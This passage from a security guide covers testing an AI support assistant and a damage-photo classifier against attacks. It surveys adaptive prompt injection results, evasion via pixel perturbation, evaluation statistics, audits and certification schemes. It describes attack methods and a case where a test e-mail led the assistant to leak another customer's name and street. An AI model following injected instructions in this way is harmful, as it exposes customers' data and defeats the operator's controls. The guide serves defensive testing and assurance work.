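ETSI doesn't define a "major" update. A new system prompt can change how the assistant responds to an attack even if the model stays the same, so at least a short test after every prompt change would be sensible.

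### Testing a classifier

The model that sorts customers' photos into "damaged", "undamaged" and "unclear" works as a classifier, and the threat to it is evasion.

Testers first set a bound on how much the attacker may change the photo. A common choice is to let every pixel value move by at most ε. If *x* is the photo, *y* its correct label, δ the change, *f* the classifier and *L* a loss that grows as the answer gets worse, the worst case inside the bound is:

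worst-case loss = max *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*), over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value *i*

Robust accuracy is the share of test photos that the classifier labels correctly for every permitted δ. Ordinary accuracy considers only δ = 0.

A simple classifier shows how tiny changes to many pixels can add up. Suppose it multiplies each of an image's 10,000 pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight, adds the results and labels the image "damaged" if the total is above zero. A photo of an intact mug scores −0.5. The attacker raises every pixel with a positive weight by ε and lowers every pixel with a negative weight by ε, which increases the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. If the average absolute value is 0.01, the sum is 100. With ε = 2/255, two steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, the score rises by 0.78 to 0.28, and the classifier labels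 the intact mug "damaged".

With ε = 1/255, the score can rise by at most 0.39, so no permitted change to the input can flip the answer. A proof like this, which covers every input within the bound, is called certified robustness.

Real image models are too complicated for this shortcut, so testers usually search for a harmful δ by following the model's gradient, which measures how the loss changes with each pixel. The OWASP AI Exchange lists the IBM Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, CleverHans and Foolbox as tools for these tests. Because a search can miss attacks, it gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, while a certificate gives a lower limit. If 630 of 1,000 photos are still classified correctly after the search, and certificates prove that 480 are robust, the true robust accuracy is between 48 and 63 percent.

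Randomised smoothing can certify larger models. The software adds random noise to many copies of the photo and takes the model's most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and that answer has a probability of at least *p* (above one half), no change with a Euclidean length below σΦ⁻¹(*p*) can alter it, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.9, this limit is 0.32. A change of that length, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a small colour photo, is about a fifth of one brightness level per value. The proof therefore covers only very small changes, and because *p* is estimated from a sample, it holds only at a stated confidence level.

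Adversarial training tries to make the model itself more robust. At each training step, the developer searches for the worst δ for the current model, then trains the model to give the correct answer on the altered photo. According to the OWASP AI Exchange, this adds a lot of computation, can overfit and may not generalise to new attack methods. The search has to run inside the training loop. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) warns, citing the history of image classifiers, that training on a fixed collection of altered images fails quickly once attackers adapt.

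Some defences hide the gradient that the tester's search relies on, so the search fails even though harmful changes to the input still exist. If a defence performs surprisingly well, the tester should also try changes developed on a similar model. If those succeed more often than changes found by searching directly, the direct search was too weak.

A certified bound on pixel changes also doesn't cover the easiest fraud, in which a customer sends an unaltered photo of someone else's broken mug. The retailer should test small changes to photos of intact goods and count only those that switch the result to "damaged", because that is the error a dishonest customer profits from. Borrowed photos need a different check, such as a search for earlier uses of the same picture.

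### Testing an application built on a language model

Text has no equally useful bound. Two messages can carry the same instruction without sharing any words, and an attacker can write an e-mail from scratch instead of altering a harmless one. Testers therefore can't calculate a worst case for the assistant and have to attack it once for each entry in the threat register.

Each test needs a goal more specific than "manipulate the assistant", so that software can check whether the attack succeeded. For example, a program can search the outgoing mail for any detail of order A sent to an address that isn't on order A. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) used programs to check for the harmful action in most scenarios, and a language model to judge whether the agent's final reply concealed it. Concealment matters to the retailer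 because the person chatting may get a normal answer while the assistant sends their data elsewhere, and a tester who reads only the replies would wrongly record the attack as failed.

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, use measures that suit the assistant well:

- *attack success rate*, the share of test cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's action;
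- *utility*, the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks, with and without an attack present;
- *success within N attempts*, the share of test cases in which at least one of N attempts works.

Tests need to report utility, the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes, alongside the attack success rate. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences, a detector called PIGuard reduced the success rate of fixed attacks on DeepSeek-v4-Pro from under 10 percent to zero, but it also reduced utility from 89.5 to 54.4 percent. A shop that installed PIGuard because of its attack success rate alone would fail to serve many more customers than it protected from attacks.

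It is useful for the retailer to count both the forbidden calls the model generates and the cases where harm occurs. If the model generates calls for 12 forbidden refunds in 300 attempts and the payment rules block all 12, no harm occurs, but the 12 calls show how much depends on those rules. Testers can also check the rules without the model by sending forbidden calls straight to the refund tool. Ordinary software returns the same result for the same call, so a few well-chosen cases per rule test that rule better than thousands of chats with the model.

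The chat entries need tests with whole conversations as well as single messages. Conley and Chang (2026) compared the two kinds of test for Cisco in *Proprietary Problems* and found that they rank models differently, so a model that ranks first on single messages may not be the best choice for a chat.

Because models may behave differently when they detect a test, the test copy of the shop should contain realistic customers, orders and correspondence.

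### Fixed attacks and adapted attacks

The easiest way to test is to replay a published set of attacks. This can show whether an update has broken something, but it is poor evidence of robustness because a real attacker sees the assistant's response and tries something else. In an adaptive test, the tester imitates this by proposing attacks, scoring the results, keeping the most promising attacks and revising them against the specific defence being tested.

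Nasr and colleagues used adapted attacks to test 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

| Kind of defence against prompt injection | Examples | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
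| Prompts that mark text or repeat the user's request | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| A second run that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | MELON | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

Attack success rates for the first two kinds had been as low as 1 and 2 percent with the fixed attacks of a standard benchmark. The first kind is closely related to the markers around e-mails in the STRIDE-AI case study, which is another reason not to rely on the 15 percent measured there.

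The attackers in the study had plenty of computing power, which a refund cheat lacks. The automated attack on the detectors also received each detector's confidence score, which the retailer doesn't disclose. Nasr and colleagues warn that the figures aren't comparable between defences, because each test followed that defence's original evaluation. The study still shows that a defence can stop most old attacks and have almost no resistance to new ones. Because of these limits, however, its results don't establish that 90 percent of attacks on the shop will work.

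On a subset of scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69 percent, while participants in a red-teaming competition with over 500 entrants collectively succeeded in all of them. The comparison favours the humans because hundreds of people had a chance to find one success, but a public chat window also gives hundreds of people that chance.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for agents that read web pages, reports similar results for newer models. On 1,024 tasks, the original injections succeeded in 0.49 to 4.00 percent of cases across seven models. With up to 64 attempts to revise them, the rates rose to between 30.66 and 95.41 percent.

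Testing with fixed attacks even ranked two models in the wrong order. Fixed attacks succeeded 0.49 percent of the time against GPT-5.5 and 2.05 percent against Claude Sonnet 5, but adapted attacks succeeded on 65.23 percent of tasks against GPT-5.5 and 30.66 percent against Sonnet 5. Success also varied with the attacker's goal. Attacks on Sonnet 5 that aimed to change its answer succeeded 40.57 percent of the time, compared with 7.90 percent for those that aimed to change something in an application. The retailer should therefore report false answers and unauthorised refunds separately.

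A test that uses a weak attacker can overstate a model's robustness. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which 16 cooperating AI agents searched for injections in 100 scenarios, with up to 320 attempts in each. When weaker Gemini models were the attackers, Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all or nearly all scenarios within 150 attempts. When Argon itself was the attacker, the attacks succeeded in 13 percent of scenarios within 150 attempts and 34 percent within 320.

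Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless actions as the attacker's goals, such as recording a blood pressure reading while the user is booking a tutor. A model that follows harmless instructions might still refuse dangerous ones. This matters less for a support assistant, because refunds are routine and the call itself doesn't look dangerous. Google also switched off the protections outside the model, so the figures don't describe its complete product. In a smaller test of the weaker Gemini 3.6 Flash with those protections on, the search still succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts.

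Defences outside the model have held up better so far. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) examined Progent, which enforces a policy on an agent's actions. Standard attacks succeeded 4.2 percent of the time and adapted ones 2.6 percent. Adapting an attack shouldn't make it less successful, so the adapted attack, which was written by hand from a single template, was probably weak. The paper describes the contrast with other defences as suggestive, not conclusive, but it is what one would expect if the rules don't depend on the attacker's wording.

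### Current success rates

Developers now publish injection rates in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes these rates, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the card's comparison with rival models. VentureBeat reported separate rates for the earlier Opus 4.6 with and without safeguards.

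The security company Gray Swan, which launched a public tracker of model risks in late 2026, provides independent figures. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the best and worst results, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds a result for Moonshot's Kimi. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself, although it has also worked with the developers whose models it ranks.

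| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate | Safeguards outside the model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% | Off | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | 78.6% | Off | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | 57.1% | On | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% | Off | VentureBeat |
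| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 0.2% | — | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same | 15 | 2.0% | — | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same | 15 | 20.0% | — | Schneier on Security |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan tracker | 15 | 2.3% | — | iAfrica |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | The same | 15 | 64.7% | — | Fakti.bg |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | The same | 15 | 94.3% | — | iAfrica |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Search by 16 agents | 150 | 13% | Off | Kurakin and colleagues |
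| Gemini 4 Argon | The same | 320 | 34% | Off | Kurakin and colleagues |

A dash means that the published comparison comes without that detail.

Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against the weakest model in the tracker about 40 times as often as against the strongest. The open models mostly did worse, so a retailer that wants to host one to save money should check its attack success rate first.

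The rows for one model differ almost as much. Opus 4.6 never failed in the coding environment but failed in most cases on the graphical interface. Gemini 4 Argon has rates of 2.3 and 34 percent from tests with different attacks, goals and numbers of attempts, and a supplier could truthfully advertise either. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of zero for Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, which is impressive but concerns Anthropic's own browser software. None of these tests included the retailer's prompt, help pages or refund tool, so the figures can help in choosing a model but can't replace a test of the assistant.

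### Rates per attempt and per attacker

Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which 464 participants attacked 13 models. Excluding exact duplicates, participants made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them for judging. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, or 12.8 percent of submissions and 3.2 percent of all attempts. Although most attempts failed, attackers broke all 13 models. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* describes the same pattern in an earlier competition, where about one chat in 25 led to a violation and attackers defeated every agent.

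The rate per attempt measures the share of malicious messages that get through. The retailer usually cares more about the rate per attacker, which is the chance that someone who keeps trying will succeed. The formula for repeated attempts converts the first rate into the second if attempts are independent, an assumption that can be checked against published figures. The Opus 4.5 figures below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

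| Model | Success at one attempt | Attempts | Prediction if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, safeguards off | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The formula overestimates attack success every time, and by more as the number of attempts grows. This is probably because attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and keep failing in others however often the attacker tries, so an average rate describes neither kind.

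An average across entry points can understate the retailer's risk. Suppose attacks through e-mail succeed in 20 percent of attempts and attacks through the other four entry points never succeed. The average success rate is 4 percent, from which the formula predicts a 34 percent chance of at least one success in ten attempts. An attacker who makes all ten attempts through e-mail has an 89 percent chance. The retailer should therefore report each entry point separately and state the number of attempts next to every rate.

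### What zero successes prove

Suppose the testers make 300 attempts on one entry and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. To find out how high it could plausibly be, we look for the rate *p* at which 300 failures in a row would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives 300 × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/300, or 1 percent. In general, after *n* independent attempts without a success, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95 percent confidence, a result known as the rule of three.

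If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who uses the full daily allowance of 100 messages has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Testers would need 3,000 attempts without a success to lower the upper limit on the success rate to 0.1 percent. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, but its failure rate on similar scenarios could still be as high as 2.3 percent.

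The uncertainty is just as large when some attempts succeed. Three successes in 300 attempts suggest a rate of 1 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.9 percent. If the count falls from three to one after an update, the update may not have improved robustness.

The calculation assumes independent attempts, but attacks in a test are often variations on a few ideas. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that many successful attacks may be one attack repeated. Removing exact duplicates, as Dziemian and colleagues did, doesn't solve this, because attacks that differ only by a comma aren't exact duplicates. If 300 attempts consist of 30 ideas with ten wordings each, the cautious figure is 3/30, or 10 percent.

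More attempts of the same kind also can't correct for a weak attacker, because the rule bounds the success rate only for attempts like those in the test. Under the rule, Gemini 4 Argon would have had an excellent result against the weaker attackers, but that result would have been useless for predicting how it would fare with Argon itself as the attacker.

### A test plan for the assistant

The controls in the register determine how much testing each entry needs. A few exact tests are enough when ordinary software enforces the rule, but when the result depends on a model's judgement, the retailer needs to test it with many attempts by an attacker who adapts.

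| Entry | Attacker's goal | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Chat text | A refund that breaks a payment rule | Forbidden calls sent directly to the tool, then 300 varied conversations |
| Chat photo | "Damaged" for an intact item | 300 photos with lettering or small pixel changes, plus an adaptive search |
| E-mail text | Details of one order reach another address | Direct tests of the address rule, then 300 varied e-mails |
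| E-mail image | Any image reaches the model | One file of each accepted type, including images inside PDFs |
| Tool reply | A courier's note reaches the model, or the chat window contacts an outside server | Planted notes and image links, checked in the logs |

The retailer's staff can run this before each release, together with about 200 ordinary customer requests to measure utility. Independent testers should do the adaptive testing and should know how the defences work, as Nasr and colleagues recommend for human red teams. Lifting the daily message limit for them also makes sense, since a real attacker can spread the same attempts over several weeks or accounts.

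After fixing a weakness, the retailer can replay the attack that exposed it, but that only tests the fix against an attack its engineers have already seen. The testers also need to try new attacks on the repaired version, and repeat the ordinary requests in case the fix blocks people with broken mugs.

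## Auditing the evidence and deciding whether the system is ready

Once the retailer has the success rates from the tests, an assessor decides whether the assistant meets each requirement. A manager with authority over the risk then decides whether customers may use it. The manager may reasonably launch a system that fails a minor requirement or hold back one that meets them all.

### From a requirement to a verdict

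ETSI's provision 5.1.2-6 limits an AI system to the permissions its functions require. The retailer claims that its mailbox complies because e-mail can't trigger a refund. An assessor can check that claim with five kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What the assessor examines | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The written rule that the mailbox account has no refund permission, with its owner and date | Whether anyone followed the rule |
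| Configuration | The account's permissions, exported while the assessor watches | Whether they were the same last month |
| Live demonstration | An engineer requests a refund with the mailbox's credential, and the payment service refuses | Whether another route leads to the refund tool |
| Logs | Every refund in the past 90 days, with the account that requested it | Whether the rule would survive an attack nobody has tried |
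| Test report | Results of varied malicious e-mails, with the versions tested | Attacks the testers didn't think of |

If the log shows no refunds from the mailbox, either the rule works or the logging is broken. The assessor can find out which by searching the log for the refusal from the live demonstration.

A demonstration is weaker evidence for a model than for ordinary software. A model that ignores one malicious e-mail in front of the assessor may still follow instructions in the next one, so the assessor also needs the test report.

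The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) combines the same kinds of evidence. To audit secure development, the auditor interviews the engineering and security leads, obtains the written process and asks for samples such as completed threat models and adversarial test logs. For input validation, the auditor also confirms that red teams tried multilingual and multimodal attacks and that the company acted on the results.

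Sampling can miss faults. Suppose employees approved 2,000 refunds last year, and 5 percent of the records lack the customer's photo. A random sample of 25 records has a 72 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 60 has a 95 percent chance. But software can check all 2,000 records for a missing photo, so the assessor should save sampling for questions that need human judgment, such as whether the photo justified the refund.

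Assessors should record the evidence, the date and the system version with each verdict. Allowing "not shown" as a verdict alongside "met" and "not met" also helps, because an assessor who received no evidence, and therefore found no fault, may otherwise record a pass.

### Who assesses and how long the result lasts

ETSI's assessment method, TS 104 216, was still unfinished in January 2026, and EN 304 223 itself doesn't specify an assessor, sample size or period of validity. Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’* describes an earlier ETSI method for internet-connected consumer devices, which manufacturers and suppliers can apply themselves. That method is an imperfect precedent because an assessor can establish whether a device has an easily guessed password but can't establish in the same way that a model resists prompt injection.

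| Scheme | Who assesses | What they examine | How long the result lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223 | Whoever the company and its customers agree on, unless TS 104 216 settles it | Evidence agreed in advance | No set period |
| HITRUST ai1 | An external assessor, followed by HITRUST's quality review | Whether the company has implemented each requirement | One year, with conditions |
| HITRUST ai2 | The same | Policy, procedure and implementation | Two years, with conditions |
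| AI Controls Matrix | An independent auditor | Documents, configurations, samples and red-team reports | Reassessment at least yearly and after significant changes |
| AIUC-1 | An accredited auditor, with AIUC running the technical tests | Production code, configuration, logs and the agent's response to attacks | 12 months, with tests at least every three months |

The HITRUST rows draw on HITRUST's sample *AI Security, 1-year (ai1) Certification Report* and its answers to common questions (HITRUST, 2024). The description of the AIUC-1 evidence comes from Sensiba, which sells these audits, and the AIUC-1 validity period comes from *AIUC-1 Certification*, a glossary page by the software vendor Fin.

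An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate lasts three years, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. Three years is reasonable for a management system but would be far too long to rely on test results for a model the supplier may replace within months.

HITRUST comes closest to setting a numerical pass mark. An ai1 certificate requires an average score of at least 83 percent across the selected requirements, according to Tevora's *Building Trust in AI*. The score measures how fully a company has implemented its controls, not how often attacks succeed. If the average were the only condition, a company assessed on all 44 requirements could pass with zero on seven and full marks on the other 37, which averages 84 percent. A buyer should therefore ask for the scores on the requirements that matter most, such as those on filtering and permissions.

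HITRUST certificates can also end early. In an r2 certification letter that IBM has published, HITRUST makes the two-year certification depend on an interim assessment, no reportable data breach and no significant change in policies, practices, controls or processes. If any condition isn't met, HITRUST investigates and may revoke the certificate. It isn't obvious whether a new model version counts as a significant change, so a certified company should ask before it updates the model.

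### Dividing the work with the model's supplier

The retailer rents its model through an API. It can set the refund rules, tool permissions, endpoint limits and detector thresholds itself, and it can keep logs and test the finished assistant by attacking it. It can't inspect the training data, the supplier's internal tests or how the supplier handles stored prompts, so it needs evidence on these from the supplier, which is the model's developer in ETSI's terms.

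| Evidence the retailer needs | What ETSI asks of the developer |
|---|---|
| Threats the developer couldn't resolve | "Shall" communicate them to system operators |
| Notice of security updates | "Shall" notify system operators |
| Findings from security tests | "Should" share them |
| Documentation of the system's design, with its guardrails and likely failures | "Shall" keep it, "should" make it available |
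| A chance to test a new model before switching | "Should" support this, for example with preview access or versioned APIs |

A supplier can therefore conform to the standard and still withhold its test findings, so if the retailer needs them, the contract has to require the supplier to share them.

Provision 5.1.3-2 on unresolved threats is stronger, but a supplier could try to satisfy it with one sentence saying that its model may be vulnerable to prompt injection. A detailed description is only recommended ("should"), so the retailer could ask which kinds of input and which model version the supplier tested, and how often attacks succeeded after a given number of attempts. The retailer needs those details for its own threat register and for the notice it owes its customers.

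Under provision 5.1.3-3, operators "should" obtain assurance that outside parties can address the risks they are responsible for. A general security certificate may not provide that assurance. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to check whether reports such as SOC 2, a common audit report on service providers, covered AI-specific risks. The retailer also can't commission a HITRUST certificate for the supplier's product, because HITRUST certifies only implemented systems and the provider of a hosted service has to certify that service itself.

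A supplier may have a good reason to refuse, since a detailed test report could help attackers. The retailer can offer to sign a confidentiality agreement, read the report without keeping a copy, or accept a letter from an independent tester who has seen it. If the supplier still refuses, the next step depends on what the evidence was meant to show:

- If the retailer can observe the behaviour, it can run its own test. It doesn't need the supplier's permission to find out how often the assistant follows instructions in e-mails, provided the contract allows such testing.
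- If it can't observe the behaviour but can limit the harm, it should assume that the supplier's control fails. For example, it can remove names and addresses from prompts if the supplier won't explain who can read stored ones.
- If neither is possible and the potential harm is serious, it should drop the feature or change supplier.

In the meantime, the verdict on the supplier's control is "not shown". The retailer should keep its request and the supplier's refusal on file as evidence of its due diligence.

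### What critics say about the certificates

A weak control can satisfy a requirement that has no performance threshold. *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, a UK government blog post by Hall, describes the provisions of EN 304 223 as clear and testable. An assessor can test whether the retailer carried out a security assessment, but the standard doesn't limit how many attacks may succeed, so the retailer could get terrible results and still meet that provision. Some AIUC-1 controls require even less. CompliancePoint lists two that begin "Implement or document guardrails", which a document alone seems to satisfy.

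The usual argument against a fixed threshold is that it would quickly become outdated, and the results in *BrowseSafe++* support this. A rule allowing at most 5 percent of fixed attacks to succeed would have passed all seven models, although adapted attacks succeeded far more often against every one. Such a threshold could do harm by giving false reassurance about a weak system.

But that is an argument only against permanent thresholds. HITRUST says it updates its controls quarterly, and Sensiba says the same of AIUC-1, so either scheme could revise its thresholds as attacks improve. A threshold can also be permanent if it applies to a rule that ordinary software enforces, such as requiring that zero refunds go to the wrong card.

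The AI Controls Matrix offers a sensible compromise for behaviour that depends on the model. It requires a testing strategy with criteria for accepting new systems, upgrades and versions. The company chooses the criteria, and an auditor can check that the company wrote them down before seeing the results. The company could still choose a lax limit, but a buyer who reads the criteria would see it.

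Another objection is that young schemes have little track record. AIUC-1 dates from 2025, and Singal (2026) reports in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* on new BSI schemes, including one for LLM performance. It takes years of incidents to find out whether certified systems suffer fewer successful attacks than similar uncertified ones. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser replies that every certification starts this way and earns credibility through scrutiny. The underlying test report can be useful to buyers even before the certificate has a reputation.

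Zeltser's more serious concern is about AIUC's incentives, because it both runs the scheme and sells insurance that the certificate makes available. The Cloud Security Alliance adds that AIUC's team helps companies close the gaps it finds before certification. Zeltser compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies that took payment from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders answer that they would lose money on insurance claims if they certified bad agents.

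That answer is somewhat persuasive, but only for losses that the insurance covers. A customer whose address leaks may suffer harm that never becomes a claim. The company that wants the certificate also chooses the auditor and decides which agent, tools and data flows the audit includes. A shop buying the retailer's assistant should therefore check that the audit covered the refund tool and the current model version, and ask for the latest quarterly test results.

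### A decision on the e-mail entry

Indirect prompt injection through e-mail text had the highest score in the register, 20 out of 25. Suppose the retailer has finished a four-week pilot in which employees checked every reply before it went out. Its evidence looks good. The address rule is in the written policy and the configuration, and a live demonstration confirmed it. In a test with 300 e-mails, the software blocked all nine of the model's attempts to send order details to the wrong person.

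The assessor then compares the test report with the system diagram and finds that the address rule covers only data from the order tool, although the assistant also searches past correspondence when it writes a reply. None of the 300 e-mails tried to exploit this search. The assessor sends one that asks how the shop handled a similar complaint, and the draft reply quotes another customer's name and street. The assistant can read every customer's correspondence, which its function doesn't require, so the assessor marks provision 5.1.2-6 as "not met".

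The permanent fix is to limit each search to the correspondence of the customer who will receive the reply. The engineers need three months to build it. Until then, the retailer allows the mailbox to search only the public help pages. This is a compensating control, a substitute that addresses the same risk in another way. Replies become less helpful, but the model can't quote past correspondence because it no longer receives any. The assessor checks the new permission, repeats the attack and asks for another 300 test e-mails that try to extract past correspondence, none of which succeeds.

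Some risk remains because an attacker can send the assistant instructions in a message that forges a customer's address as the sender. The reply goes to the real customer, so the attacker learns nothing, but the attacker can influence what the customer receives from the shop's genuine address. Software removes links to other websites, but the reply could still tell the customer to call a fraudulent phone number.

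The controls don't make it harder to send a malicious e-mail, so the likelihood stays at 4. The impact falls from 5 to 3 because the attack can mislead a customer but no longer exposes anyone's data. The new score is 12, which is still high.

| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Evidence held | Policy, configuration, demonstration, pilot logs and two rounds of 300 test e-mails |
| Gap found | The mailbox could search all past correspondence |
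| Compensating control | The mailbox searches only public help pages |
| Residual risk | A misleading message from the shop's address; score 12, high |
| Alternative rejected | Employees approve every reply |
| Decision | Ready for automatic replies, on condition that the search restriction stays in place |
| Signed by | Customer service director, 1 December 2026 |
| Expires | 28 February 2027 |

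ETSI refers to an organisation's risk tolerance but doesn't specify who must accept the remaining risk. The mailbox manager shouldn't sign off on it, because the manager would be judging their own controls. The assessor shouldn't either, because a later audit would then have to examine the assessor's own decision. The director should sign, because the director has authority over both the service and the budget for the alternative, which is to have employees approve every reply. At 400 e-mails a day and one minute each, that would take almost seven hours a day, but a director who considers fraud against customers intolerable could still choose it.

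An expiry date has little effect unless it triggers a change. Here, the software returns to the pilot arrangement on 1 March, and employees approve each reply until the director signs a new decision. The chat has its own entries and decisions, so it can stay open.

The retailer should now add to its customer notice about unresolved threats that it never asks anyone by e-mail to phone a number or make a payment.

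### What reopens the decision

Some events invalidate part of the evidence before it expires. The retailer then has to work out which results still apply, but it doesn't have to repeat the whole audit.

| Event | Evidence that no longer counts | What the retailer does before relying on the decision again |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Test results that depended on the old model's behaviour | Repeats the e-mail tests and tries new attacks |
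| New tool | The list of permissions and the impact score | Checks what the tool can read or change, then tests it with malicious e-mails |
| New modality, such as e-mailed images | The assurance that images never reach the model | Adds a control for images, tests it and makes a separate decision |
| Incident | The verdict on every control the attack got past | Finds the cause, tests the repair and obtains a new signature |

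The address rule would still work after a change of model because it runs in ordinary software. But it might fail if the retailer added a tool that could change the e-mail address on an order. An attacker could have the address changed first and then ask for the details, and the software would send them to the attacker without breaking the rule.

When ETSI announced TS 104 008, it argued that traditional point-in-time audits "are no longer sufficient" for AI systems that keep changing. The retailer can collect some of its evidence automatically. A nightly program can compare the mailbox's permissions with the approved list and send the payment service a forbidden request to check that the service refuses it. The program would be unreliable at judging whether a politely worded reply could mislead a customer, so a person still needs to read a sample of replies.

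A model update is harder to manage if the supplier makes it without notice. The retailer should request a fixed model version where the API offers one and record the version used for every reply. If the version changes unexpectedly, employees can go back to approving the mailbox's replies until the tests are complete.

After an incident, the retailer needs a safe version of the assistant to go back to. ETSI says operators "shall" create, test and maintain a recovery plan and "should" ensure that they can restore a known good state. For the assistant, that state includes the system prompt, the search index and the tool permissions, which the retailer can back up. It also includes the model, which only the supplier can restore, so the contract should require the supplier to keep the previous version available until the retailer has tested the new one.
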